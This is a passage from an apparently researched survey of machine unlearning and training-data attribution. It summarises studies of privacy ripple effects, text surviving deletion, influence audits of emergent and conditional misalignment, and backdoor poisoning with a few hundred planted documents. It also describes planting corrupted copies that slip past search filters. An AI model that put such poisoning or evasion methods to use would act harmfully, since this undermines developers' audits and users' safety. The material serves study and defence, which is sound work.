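Deleting the images in 50 rounds of 100, and measuring exposure again after each round, didn't help either.

Their own explanation is that ordinary images become outliers once more extreme ones nearby are gone. To test it, they took the ten images whose exposure had risen most, excluding any with duplicates. They measured exposure as the attack's advantage over guessing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting all 5,000 images had raised the average advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only the 25 images that most influenced each one's exposure produced more than half of that increase, so a few neighbours had provided much of each image's protection. For ten random images, deleting 25 others raised the advantage by only 0.08, which suggests that the effect is concentrated in a second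 layer of fairly unusual images.

Because of this effect, people who ask a company to delete their data can expose someone else whose data looked safe in an earlier audit. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this on purpose by requesting the deletion of the examples that hide a chosen target. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where removing some email addresses from the training data and retraining allowed the researchers to extract others.

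### Does private training prevent it?

Carlini and colleagues argue that defences are unlikely to work without a rigorous guarantee. The standard guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing any one example can change the probability of any training result. Developers usually achieve it by capping each example's contribution to every training step and adding random noise. The limit holds for every possible dataset, so deleting some examples can't push another past the limit. But the limit may be loose. At ε = 10, a common setting, the guarantee allows one example to change a probability by a factor of up to about 22,000, plus a small additional amount.

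An example could therefore become much more exposed without breaking the guarantee, so researchers have to check whether this happens. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes a defence that adds noise to every training step and gives the most exposed records less weight. Exposure fell for both those records and the rest, with no sign of risk moving from one group to the other, though the defence's developers didn't study this closely.

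Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, looked for the onion effect more directly. Their defence combines differentially private training with a filter that repeatedly discards the most atypical examples, the kind of deletion that exposed new images in CIFAR-10. They trained 1,000 models at ε = 10 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and planted a blank image in the training data of half of them. They then estimated how exposed every other training image was with the filter on, and found none as exposed as the blank image had been with the filter off.

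This rules out the worst outcome, in which the filter protects one extreme example by leaving another equally exposed. It doesn't rule out a smaller onion effect, because an ordinary digit could have become several times as exposed as before and still stayed below the blank image's level. To detect that, the researchers would have to compare each image's exposure with the filter on and off.

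## Does deleting data show that a model no longer knows something?

A private citizen may ask a developer to delete their records from a model's training data, a publisher may want the model to stop reciting a book, and a safety team may want it to lose dangerous knowledge. Researchers often judge success in all three cases by whether the model ends up like one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten.

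### The retraining standard

Let D be the training data, F the forget set and A the training algorithm. Training is random, so A(D∖F) is a distribution over models. An unlearning algorithm takes the original model and adjusts it, which produces another distribution, U. The usual definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues trace to differential privacy, requires two inequalities to hold for every set R of possible models:

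Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, any type of model is at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. Retraining meets the standard exactly, and most unlearning methods try to approximate its result with less computation.

The standard is a leave-group-out test that compares the adjusted model's behaviour with v(D∖F), but it doesn't require v(D∖F) to be low. Suppose v is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, and a hundred documents contain the answer. Deleting ten of them might lower v from 0.99 to 0.98. An unlearning algorithm that did nothing would then nearly meet the standard on this question, even though the model would still know the answer.

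### Removing examples and removing a behaviour

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dataset of shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, which meets the retraining standard, the model gets the star wrong because few other stars remain to learn from. It still gets both circles right because many other circles remain. If the aim was to remove the ability to recognise circles and stars, the model should fail on all of them, including those outside the forget set.

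They call this broader aim unlearning. If F* is the set of all examples in D of the unwanted behaviour, the target is A(D∖F*), even though the algorithm receives only F, which may be a small part of F*.

How much untraining should change a model depends on how much the forget set affects the model's answers to its own examples and to others. If both effects are small, the right response is to leave the model alone. If the examples affect only themselves, the model should fail on them and nothing else. If they also affect other examples, it should get worse at those too. A model trained with differential privacy already limits the effect of any one example, so deleting one person's single record may require no change. (The guarantee weakens for larger requests, with ε growing in proportion to the number of records.)

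Removing a behaviour is harder to define. A forget set of tabby cat photographs could stand for tabbies, cats or pets, and we can't tell which from the examples alone. Triantafillou and colleagues also exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because a model can learn these from so many examples that there may be no natural subset F* to remove.

The difference matters in practice. In experiments on corrupted training data, methods designed for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples.

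### Deleting text and training again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did the retraining that unlearning methods try to approximate. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They trained models with the same design as GPT-2 on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents.
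3. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences, which made up about 0.05% of the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word, and the share was similar for models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The deletion was perfect by the retraining standard, since each new model is the reference an unlearning method would have to match.

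Liu and colleagues then tried stricter filters. The strictest deleted any text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. This removed about 31% of the training data, and the retrained model still completed about 1% of the sequences.

To find out why, they searched the original data for text similar to a random sample of the surviving sequences. Every sequence in the sample had near-duplicates that the filter had missed. One came from a genealogy website's page about where the Irish McSweeney family came from, and another from the same site's page on the English Ragsdale family. The pages have the same wording apart from the names and dates, so a model can learn it from pages about other families. Another sequence was a standard definition of dyslexia.

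A filter that looks for 20 matching tokens leaves shorter overlaps in the data, and a model can piece a passage together from them. Under the strictest filter, the sequences a model could still complete were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Models trained on other data could complete many of these too, which suggests that no particular document was responsible. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model reproducing distinctive text without having seen something close to it.

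The deletion may have caused only part of the drop in completed sequences from 100% to 40%. Liu and colleagues chose sequences that one particular model had completed, and a second model trained on exactly the same data would probably have missed some of them.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-deletion experiment on OLMo-2, an open language model, using 210 billion tokens. They picked 1,000 sequences that an existing version of the model had memorised and replaced every training passage that contained one. The new model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still completed 74.4% of the sequences. When they tested the existing model at different points in its training, it completed the most at the point they had used to select the sequences, as we would expect if selection inflates the starting figure.

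Software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the texts that the OLMo-2 model had memorised. This probably helps explain the high survival rate, since the same licence appears in many files with a different year or copyright holder. We therefore can't infer much from this result about how often a model would still complete a private letter that appeared once in its training data. We expect deletion to work much better for such a letter, because it has no near-copies.

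### What counts as a copy?

One response is that these texts were never really deleted. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that near-duplicates of a training sequence are functionally part of the training data. It therefore counts a sequence as a member if the data contains anything within a chosen distance of it, such as a set number of differing tokens. By this definition, many of the sequences that survived exact deletion were still in the training data.

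That definition is sensible, but someone still has to choose the distance. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed that a search for matching phrases can fail badly. They took recent texts that the models couldn't have seen, including a social media post about tokens, and made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. They replaced about half of the tokens with random ones in some copies and randomly switched letters between upper and lower case in others. After brief further training on the copies with random tokens, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the original post word for word, although no copy contained a long run of the original tokens. An attacker could use this method to plant text that a developer's search would not find.

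Songs and books raise the same difficulty even without an attacker. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched a large collection of training text for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Runs of five words found in the collection covered 94.2% of the song, and runs of 25 words covered 56.4%. The matches came from at least 147 documents. The words appeared on lyrics pages, but also in a computer program, a newspaper report about a flash mob, and a restaurant review that used the chorus to describe a sandwich.

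Some of a song's lyrics can appear in text older than the song. A collection assembled before The Weeknd released "Red Terror" already contained about a fifth of its lyrics, measured in runs of seven words, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Removing a forget set made up of every copy of the song would leave the poem in the data.

Jha and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer builds a forget set by searching. For each of six models, they chose 50 songs and books that the model could partly recite, used a standard keyword search to find related documents, and ran an unlearning algorithm on the results. For one of the collections they searched, unlearning reduced the number of passages the models could recite by an average of 21% for the chosen works and 23% for works they had not chosen. When they used the test passages as the forget set, the models almost entirely stopped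 reciting the chosen works, but they also lost many passages from other works, and some models got worse at general tasks.

These results show that a developer can know exactly which text to suppress and still lack a forget set that removes only that text. They don't show how well deletion itself would work, because Jha and colleagues didn't retrain the models. The unlearning algorithm may have caused much of the collateral damage.

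### When the outputs look forgotten

A model retrained from scratch without a text can still recite it. Methods that adjust an existing model instead can make it stop giving an answer while it keeps the information needed to produce that answer.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, showed this with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a language model that had learned all the answers and applied unlearning methods to remove ten of the authors. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. After enough steps, the model no longer gave those authors' full names when asked.

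They then trained the model a little more on one of two harmless datasets. The first asked other questions about the deleted authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, worded like the questions the model had stopped answering. The second dataset restored more of the missing names with all three unlearning methods. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the second dataset restored names within a few updates, while the first restored none.

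This is strong evidence that the names were still in the model. They are invented and don't appear in the second dataset, so a model that had never seen them could hardly have produced them. The result also suggests that unlearning had mainly suppressed answers to questions with a particular wording. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, later training restored much less.

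Another approach is to look inside the model, because it may retain information that its outputs don't show, much as self-repair can mask what an ablated component was doing. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used several methods to remove one class from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They also trained ten models from scratch without that class, plus an eleventh to check their measurements.

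To compare two models, they recorded each model's activity for each photograph in the layer just before the output. They then worked out which photographs each model treats as similar and scored how well the two patterns agree, on a scale where 1 is a match. The table gives each model's average score against the ten retrained models on photographs from the deleted class.

| Model | Accuracy on deleted class | Accuracy on other classes | Similarity to retrained models |
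|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 |
| Eleventh retrained model | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 |

Pairs of retrained models had similarity scores of about 0.78 to 0.84. None of the four unlearning methods came close to that range, although all four look successful when judged by accuracy alone. SCRUB and Amnesiac produced models that were less similar to the retrained models than the original model was before unlearning.

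A low similarity score shows that a model differs from a retrained one, but not that it still holds the deleted information. For example, multiplying one neuron's activity by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten can change the score without changing the model's outputs. Yong and colleagues stress that the test is also one-sided, because a model that scores within the normal range could still differ in ways the measure misses.

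They therefore tested whether the models could relearn the deleted class from five photographs. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90% accuracy on the class, after 44 to 48 passes through the photographs. SSD models needed only 25 to 35 passes and did better on the other classes, which suggests they had kept something useful. SCRUB models needed four or five passes, but their accuracy on every other class fell to zero, so they may simply have learned to give everything the same label. Amnesiac models, which were the least like the retrained ones, never recovered in the time allowed. The similarity score is therefore a poor guide to how much of the deleted class a model can recover.

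### What the model alone cannot tell us

All these checks depend on knowing how a retrained model would behave. Usually nobody has retrained the model, and an auditor may have only the model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that this can be too little information.

Their simplest example is a model that consists of a single number, the smallest positive example in its training data. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3 and 5, and another has them at 3 and 9. Both produce the model "3". Retraining without the 3 gives 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. An unlearning algorithm given only the model and the forget set, here the 3, receives the same input in both cases, so it can't reliably give the right answer in both.

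Adding random noise to the output doesn't solve the problem. Suppose N datasets all produce the same model, but retraining after the same deletion gives a clearly different model for each. The algorithm has only one output distribution for all of them. To match every retrained model reasonably well, this distribution would have to put substantial probability near each one, but its total probability is only 1. Radić and colleagues use this to prove that ε must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of N if the algorithm must also leave a model roughly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. For one standard type of linear classifier, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, and no fixed ε works for every dataset.

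If a developer deletes the 3 and hands over a model that outputs 5, an auditor can't tell whether that output is correct without knowing whether the next example was 5 or 9. Leave-one-out effects don't determine joint effects, and here even the complete trained model doesn't determine the effect of removing one example. To check the result, the auditor needs some of the remaining data or records from training.

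A model could avoid this problem by storing more information. To handle the deletion of up to m examples, the one-number model would also need to keep something like the next m positive examples. Radić and colleagues show that the information it must store grows roughly in proportion to m. They also construct datasets for ridge regression, a common form of linear regression, on which every fitted coefficient is zero. It is therefore impossible to tell from the fitted model which of these datasets produced it, but deleting one example can require different coefficients for different datasets.

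These are worst-case results for simple models. They don't rule out methods that work on ordinary requests, and they wouldn't apply to a model that memorised its whole training set. Large neural networks do memorise some of their training data, but whether they memorise enough, in a form that an unlearning algorithm could use, is an open question.

### When the narrow standard is the right one

The retraining standard still suits some purposes. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for it. Triantafillou and colleagues prefer a different name, but both papers distinguish meeting this standard from changing what a model can do.

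The narrow standard fits a legal right to deletion well. Suppose a model can still state someone's date of birth after retraining without that person's records. It must have learned or inferred the date from something else, perhaps a newspaper article. The developer has still honoured the request to stop using those records, and whether to keep the article is a separate question. However, the forget set must include any copies of the person's records, and the standard doesn't prevent deletion from leaving other people more exposed, as in the privacy onion effect.

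The standard also specifies what the model should be like afterwards, which requests to remove knowledge often fail to do. Yoon, Jun and No ask whether a model that has forgotten that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Similarly, someone who wants a model to forget how to make bombs has to decide how much ordinary chemistry it should forget too. These are policy decisions, and retraining can't settle them unless somebody first decides which data to leave out.

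The narrow standard sometimes requires more than a test of outputs would. Yoon, Jun and No imagine a developer who trained a model on maths solutions without permission and now has to remove them. The developer could pass a simple test of outputs by blocking answers to those problems. But if the solutions also made the model better at maths in general, the developer would have to remove that improvement too, because a model retrained without the solutions would lack it.

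Using a retrained model as the standard also changes what counts as a good score. Many evaluations treat a lower score on the forget set as better, but a retrained model can answer some of those questions correctly, so a model that refuses them all doesn't match it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, for example, an attack that tries to detect whether photographs of the deleted class were in the training data scored 26.3% on the eleventh retrained model and 4.2% on the Amnesiac model. By the retraining standard, this gap suggests a problem with the Amnesiac model, even though its lower score would usually be considered better.

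The publisher and the safety team need a different test, because they care about what the model can produce, regardless of which data it learned from. Liu and colleagues warn that even perfect unlearning may not stop a model from generating a particular text. The publisher should therefore check whether the model still recites the book, and the safety team should check whether it can still help with the dangerous task. Each should run its check before and after some further training.

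## Can influence scores find the data behind a bad behaviour?

Before a safety team can delete the data behind a bad behaviour, it has to find that data. An influence-based audit has four steps:

1. Train a model and measure how often it misbehaves.
2. Score every training example by its estimated effect on the misbehaviour.
3. Remove the top-scoring examples and train again on the rest.
4. Measure the misbehaviour again, and compare it with a model trained after removing the same number of random examples.

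The random comparison matters because training on less harmful data can reduce misbehaviour whichever examples go.

Many of these audits study emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning (further training) on narrow harmful material makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a feature inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on bad answers may therefore strengthen a villainous character that the model could already imitate. If so, thousands of different examples could all strengthen the same character, and removing any one of them would change little.

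### Filtering bad advice

Besides the career-advice audit described at the start, Paulo and colleagues ran two others, on advice about cars and education. They mostly used OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 9. They counted answers that scored below 3 as misaligned. They ran each filtering experiment with 12 random seeds to average out training noise.

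An influence score needs a gradient for the behaviour, which here is "giving misaligned answers". The researchers took answers from the misaligned model and weighted each one by how far its score was from the average for that question. This cancels what all the answers have in common, such as being in English. They then scored the training examples using EK-FAC, a standard approximation to the Hessian, and again without the Hessian, by measuring how closely each example's gradient pointed in the same direction as the behaviour's. The two sets of scores largely agreed.

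| OLMo 3 7B, career advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | under 5% |
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| Random 20% removed | about 45% |
| Top-scoring 20% removed | about 40% |
| Lowest-scoring 20% removed | almost 55% |
| Only 5% kept, depending on which | 20% to 60% |

The scores contain information, since removing the top fifth of examples and removing the bottom fifth gave results about 15 points apart. Repeating the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference. WildGuard, an existing classifier of harmful text, was much less useful. Removing the examples it rated most harmful barely changed the rate, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

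Paulo and colleagues also sorted the examples by score, split them into ten equal groups and trained a model on each group alone. The top tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the bottom tenth about 20 points less. The misalignment rate mostly fell from one group to the next, so the scores are informative in the middle of the ranking as well as at the ends.

The results also show how redundant the data are. If we divide the dataset into five random fifths, removing any one of them barely changes the rate, so their five effects add up to about zero. But removing all five means not fine-tuning at all, which lowers the rate by at least 40 points. A random 5% of the data (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. We therefore can't infer much from the five-point drop about how much misalignment the top-scoring examples can cause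 by themselves.

Removing the lowest-scoring fifth makes the model worse, which suggests that this advice was protective, yet models trained only on low-scoring examples still became misaligned. This is probably because mild bad advice dilutes worse advice. One of the lowest-scoring examples recommends a free beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years' experience who had asked for an advanced one. One of the highest-scoring tells a digital strategist to avoid courses altogether and post on social media at random. Models trained only on the lowest-scoring fifth also learned the narrow task less well, giving bad career advice slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%.

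Which examples matter most depends on the model, so a list of harmful examples from one model's audit is an unreliable guide to another's. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and some pairs of models had negative correlations for the other two datasets. Paulo and colleagues repeated the audit on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, and removing the top fifth always left less misalignment than removing the bottom fifth. But when they filtered OLMo's data using another model's scores, the effect was generally smaller than with OLMo's own.

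### Scoring examples against a concept

A standard influence function estimates which training examples made a particular answer more likely, so its scores can reflect incidental features of that answer. In *Concept Influence*, a misaligned model answered a question about revenge with a passage that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. The topics with the most influence on this answer included legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

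*Concept Influence* instead estimates each example's effect on an internal direction v that represents a trait such as "evil". Let f_v measure how strongly the model's activity on a test answer points along v. The score is

∇f_v · H⁻¹∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the training example's loss. This is the usual influence function with f_v as the behaviour.

The paper also derives two faster methods by dropping parts of this formula. Vector Filter measures how strongly the training example activates the direction. Projection Difference starts with the same measurement and subtracts the activation produced by the answer the model would have given anyway. On 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference took 142 seconds and the full method took 1,170 seconds.

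The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. The researchers removed increasing shares of the data from the top or bottom of each ranking and retrained the models. Removing top-scoring examples consistently lowered the trait, and the new score worked better than the ordinary influence function. The methods that need less compute also beat ordinary influence when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes.

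Training on only the top 10% to 20% of the examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on all of them. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the selected examples scored about ten times as high.

A mixed dataset is an easier test in one respect, because a method can do well just by separating benign examples from bad ones. But that is a different task from finding the examples that cause the bad behaviour. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice equally, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%.

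When a filter can remove enough examples to cover all the bad data, its ability to recognise that data matters more. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed 6,000 examples with each of several methods.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
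|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier of internal activity) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC did little better than random removal. With 800 answers per model, the gap of 1.8 points is about one standard error, before counting variation between training runs. EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activity-based method but left twice as much misalignment, so the number of bad examples removed doesn't determine how much misalignment remains. When harmful text is easy to recognise, asking a language model to read it may work better than estimating its influence.

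### Audits of ordinary training data

The audits above used data that researchers had deliberately made harmful. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies a problem that arose by accident. Developers had trained OLMo 2 7B on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time if the prompt added "no more than 50 words".

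Goodfire's researchers found 150 prompts that showed the same change. They averaged the difference in internal activity between the harmful answers and the refusals, then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's answers matched that average. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%. Removing the same number with a language-model judge or a gradient-based method reduced harmful answers less, though both did better at the smallest removal size tested.

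Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on the top-ranked pairs cut harmful answers by 78%. This is a less direct measure of the pairs' contribution, because swapping also teaches the model to refuse. The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair that included an answer by any of four language models, out of the 20 that had written the data. If all 20 appeared equally often, those pairs would make up over a third of the dataset, so the result isn't directly comparable with removing 30,000 pairs. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models.

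Rosser and Lee had much less success with general habits. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 ordinary examples and chose seven behaviours that became more common, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of the examples. Only refusal of harmful requests consistently fell more than it did when they removed examples at random.

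Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data to target these phrases didn't make the model use them less. Even deleting all the bold formatting from the training text didn't make the model use less bold. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these habits in earlier training, as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning in a chat format brings them out. In that case the fine-tuning examples are interchangeable, and the habits come from data that the audit never scored. Their experiment used a small sample and a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. A reader who replied to them tried to replicate one of the differences they started from, a rise from 29% to 96%, and measured 69% instead of 29% for the starting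 model, possibly because the questions differed.

Refusal was the exception, and the problem Goodfire studied was also a failure to refuse. Perhaps models learn when to refuse from fairly few, recognisable examples. Rosser and Lee strengthened the case by adding examples as well as removing them. A model trained only on coding problems didn't learn to refuse, but it did when they added the quarter of the data that scored highest for refusal.

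### Groups and single examples

Each of these audits tests the scores on hundreds or thousands of examples at once. A ranking can pass even if many of its individual scores are wrong, because the errors partly average out within a large group.

Checking one example's score is far harder than checking the group's effect. If the 1,180 top-scoring career examples shared the five-point drop equally, each would account for about 0.004 points. Detecting a difference that small at two standard errors would take about a billion answers with the example and another billion without it, even if training added no noise. Paulo and colleagues had 5,280 answers for each filtered dataset, 440 from each of 12 runs. An auditor can therefore justify removing the group but can't show that a particular example made the model misbehave.

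A successful removal also doesn't show that the audit found the most influential group. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes how an example can rank too low on a list of individual effects to be selected, yet belong to the group whose removal would change the model most. One remedy is to remove the top example, refit the model, rescore the rest and repeat. *Most Influential Subset Selection* found that this worked better than a single ranking on three datasets, though it can fail when similar examples mask one another's effects, because an early wrong choice stays in the group. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't reveal interactions between types of examples.

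### When the filtered model looks clean

The language-model filter in Rosser and Lee's finance test left 163 bad examples in the data, and the retrained model gave no misaligned answers. This result doesn't show that those 163 examples were harmless.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* gives a reason to doubt that influence scores can find the data behind a bad behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that were bad. Misalignment appeared in their tests once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the internal feature linked to villainous characters was more active with only 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Below these thresholds, removing a bad example doesn't change the misalignment score, even if it changes something inside the model.

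The test questions may also miss the misbehaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

The same pattern appeared after fine-tuning on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. Fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples after the insecure code didn't fully remove the problem.

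A filter that catches most of the bad examples leaves a similar mixture of a little harmful data and much more benign data. An auditor should therefore also test the retrained model on prompts that resemble the removed data. Even then, a clean result applies only to that mixture. If someone later reuses the remaining bad examples in a smaller dataset, those examples may make up a much larger share of it.

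### Planted documents

The hardest data to audit may be documents that an attacker has planted. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the data. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

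If there are 500 planted documents, each one is dispensable. An auditor could remove 250 at random, and the remaining 250 should still be enough to produce the behaviour. With only 250 planted documents, this is less certain, because Souly and colleagues didn't test numbers between 100 and 250. If 250 were the exact minimum, every document would be essential, but the minimum is unlikely to be exactly 250 at all four model sizes.

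A filter therefore has to catch enough documents to bring the number below the threshold. Leaving 100 would be low enough, which means finding 80% of 500 documents or 60% of 250. If auditors correctly identified and removed 200 out of 500, retraining would probably not change the behaviour, and they might wrongly conclude that none of those 200 were responsible.

Ranking documents by the effect of removing each one alone could also place a whole cluster of near-identical documents below an unrelated example that matters much less than the cluster. In the earlier five-copy example, removing all the copies had 25 times the effect of removing one, and *Most Influential Subset Selection* proves that this ratio has no upper limit in linear regression.

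*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports an audit of planted examples in Qwen3-8B that fits this pattern. Choosing examples at random removed 10.5% of the planted ones, and the attack still worked 81% of the time after retraining. The best version of gradient similarity found 22% of them, but the attack still worked 80% of the time. Judged only by the retrained models, the two lists would seem equally useless, although one contained twice as many planted examples. A method that compares internal representations found 49% on average and reduced the attack's success to 57%, with a spread of 41 points. The attack may have failed in some runs and survived in others, which would happen if its success depended on a threshold.

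Researchers can test attribution methods without relying on retraining if they already know which examples someone planted. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes a test in which 1% of the training images had a small pattern in one corner, and each method had to retrieve the images responsible for a prediction. Influence-based methods did poorly. The paper separates this test from checking whether removing a group changes the prediction, since a group can pass the removal test without containing the examples that drove the prediction. An auditor doesn't have the list of planted examples, so this test can only help choose a method in advance.

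## What can be measured instead?

Leave-one-out measures an item's effect when all the other items are present. The alternatives measure its effect with different subsets of the other items present, or measure the combined effect of particular items. They usually need many more runs, and most also assume something about the set function v.

### Shapley and Banzhaf values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to divide winnings among players who cooperate. Suppose we add n items one at a time in a random order and record how much v changes when item i arrives. The Shapley value is the average change over all n! orders:

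φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every subset S of the other items.

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the items in S arrive before i.

In the OR system, the first part to arrive raises v from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In the AND system, the first adds nothing and the second raises v from 0 to 1. Each part comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is ½ in both systems. The Shapley value therefore credits the redundant parts of the OR, to which leave-one-out gives 0. But it can't distinguish the OR from the AND, whereas leave-one-out can, because it gives 1 to each part of the AND.

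Shapley values add up to v(D) − v(∅), the effect of removing all the data. If any one of m duplicates is enough to produce a behaviour, then whatever order they are added in, only the first changes anything, so each duplicate gets 1/m of the effect.

The Banzhaf value averages the same changes but gives every subset of the other items equal weight, which amounts to keeping each of them with probability ½. With m duplicates, each one matters only if the other m − 1 are all missing, so its value is (½)^(m−1) of their joint effect. Five duplicates get 1/16 each, which adds up to 5/16.

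To relate these measures, we can average an item's effect over random subsets that keep each of the other items independently with probability p. If any one of five items is enough, an item matters only when the other four are absent, so its average effect is (1 − p)⁴, as with the copies of a fact. If all five are needed, an item matters only when the other four are present, so its average effect is p⁴.

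| Chance of keeping each other item | Measure | Any one of five is enough | All five are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adding the item alone | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | | 0.656 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | Banzhaf value | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | | 0.0001 | 0.656 |
| 1 | Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all values from 0 to 1 | Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Redundancy is hard to detect in large subsets because other items can make up for the one removed. Small subsets reveal it better, but they often lack the combinations of items needed to detect complementarity. Measuring the effect at both a high and a low p distinguishes redundant items from complementary ones, much as circuit searches do when they combine noising and denoising.

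Computing exact Shapley values for 20 items requires measuring all of the roughly one million subsets, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample. For training data, each subset needs another training run. Banzhaf values make better use of those runs, because each model trained on a random half of the data helps estimate every example's value. Feldman and Zhang's study of memorisation reused models in the same way.

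### Values are a poor guide to pruning

Developers may want to shrink a dataset by deleting the examples that matter least. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, give an example with eight training points in four clusters. A model handles test points near a cluster correctly if it trained on at least one point from that cluster. If each cluster is worth 1, the points have these values:

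| Points in the cluster | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
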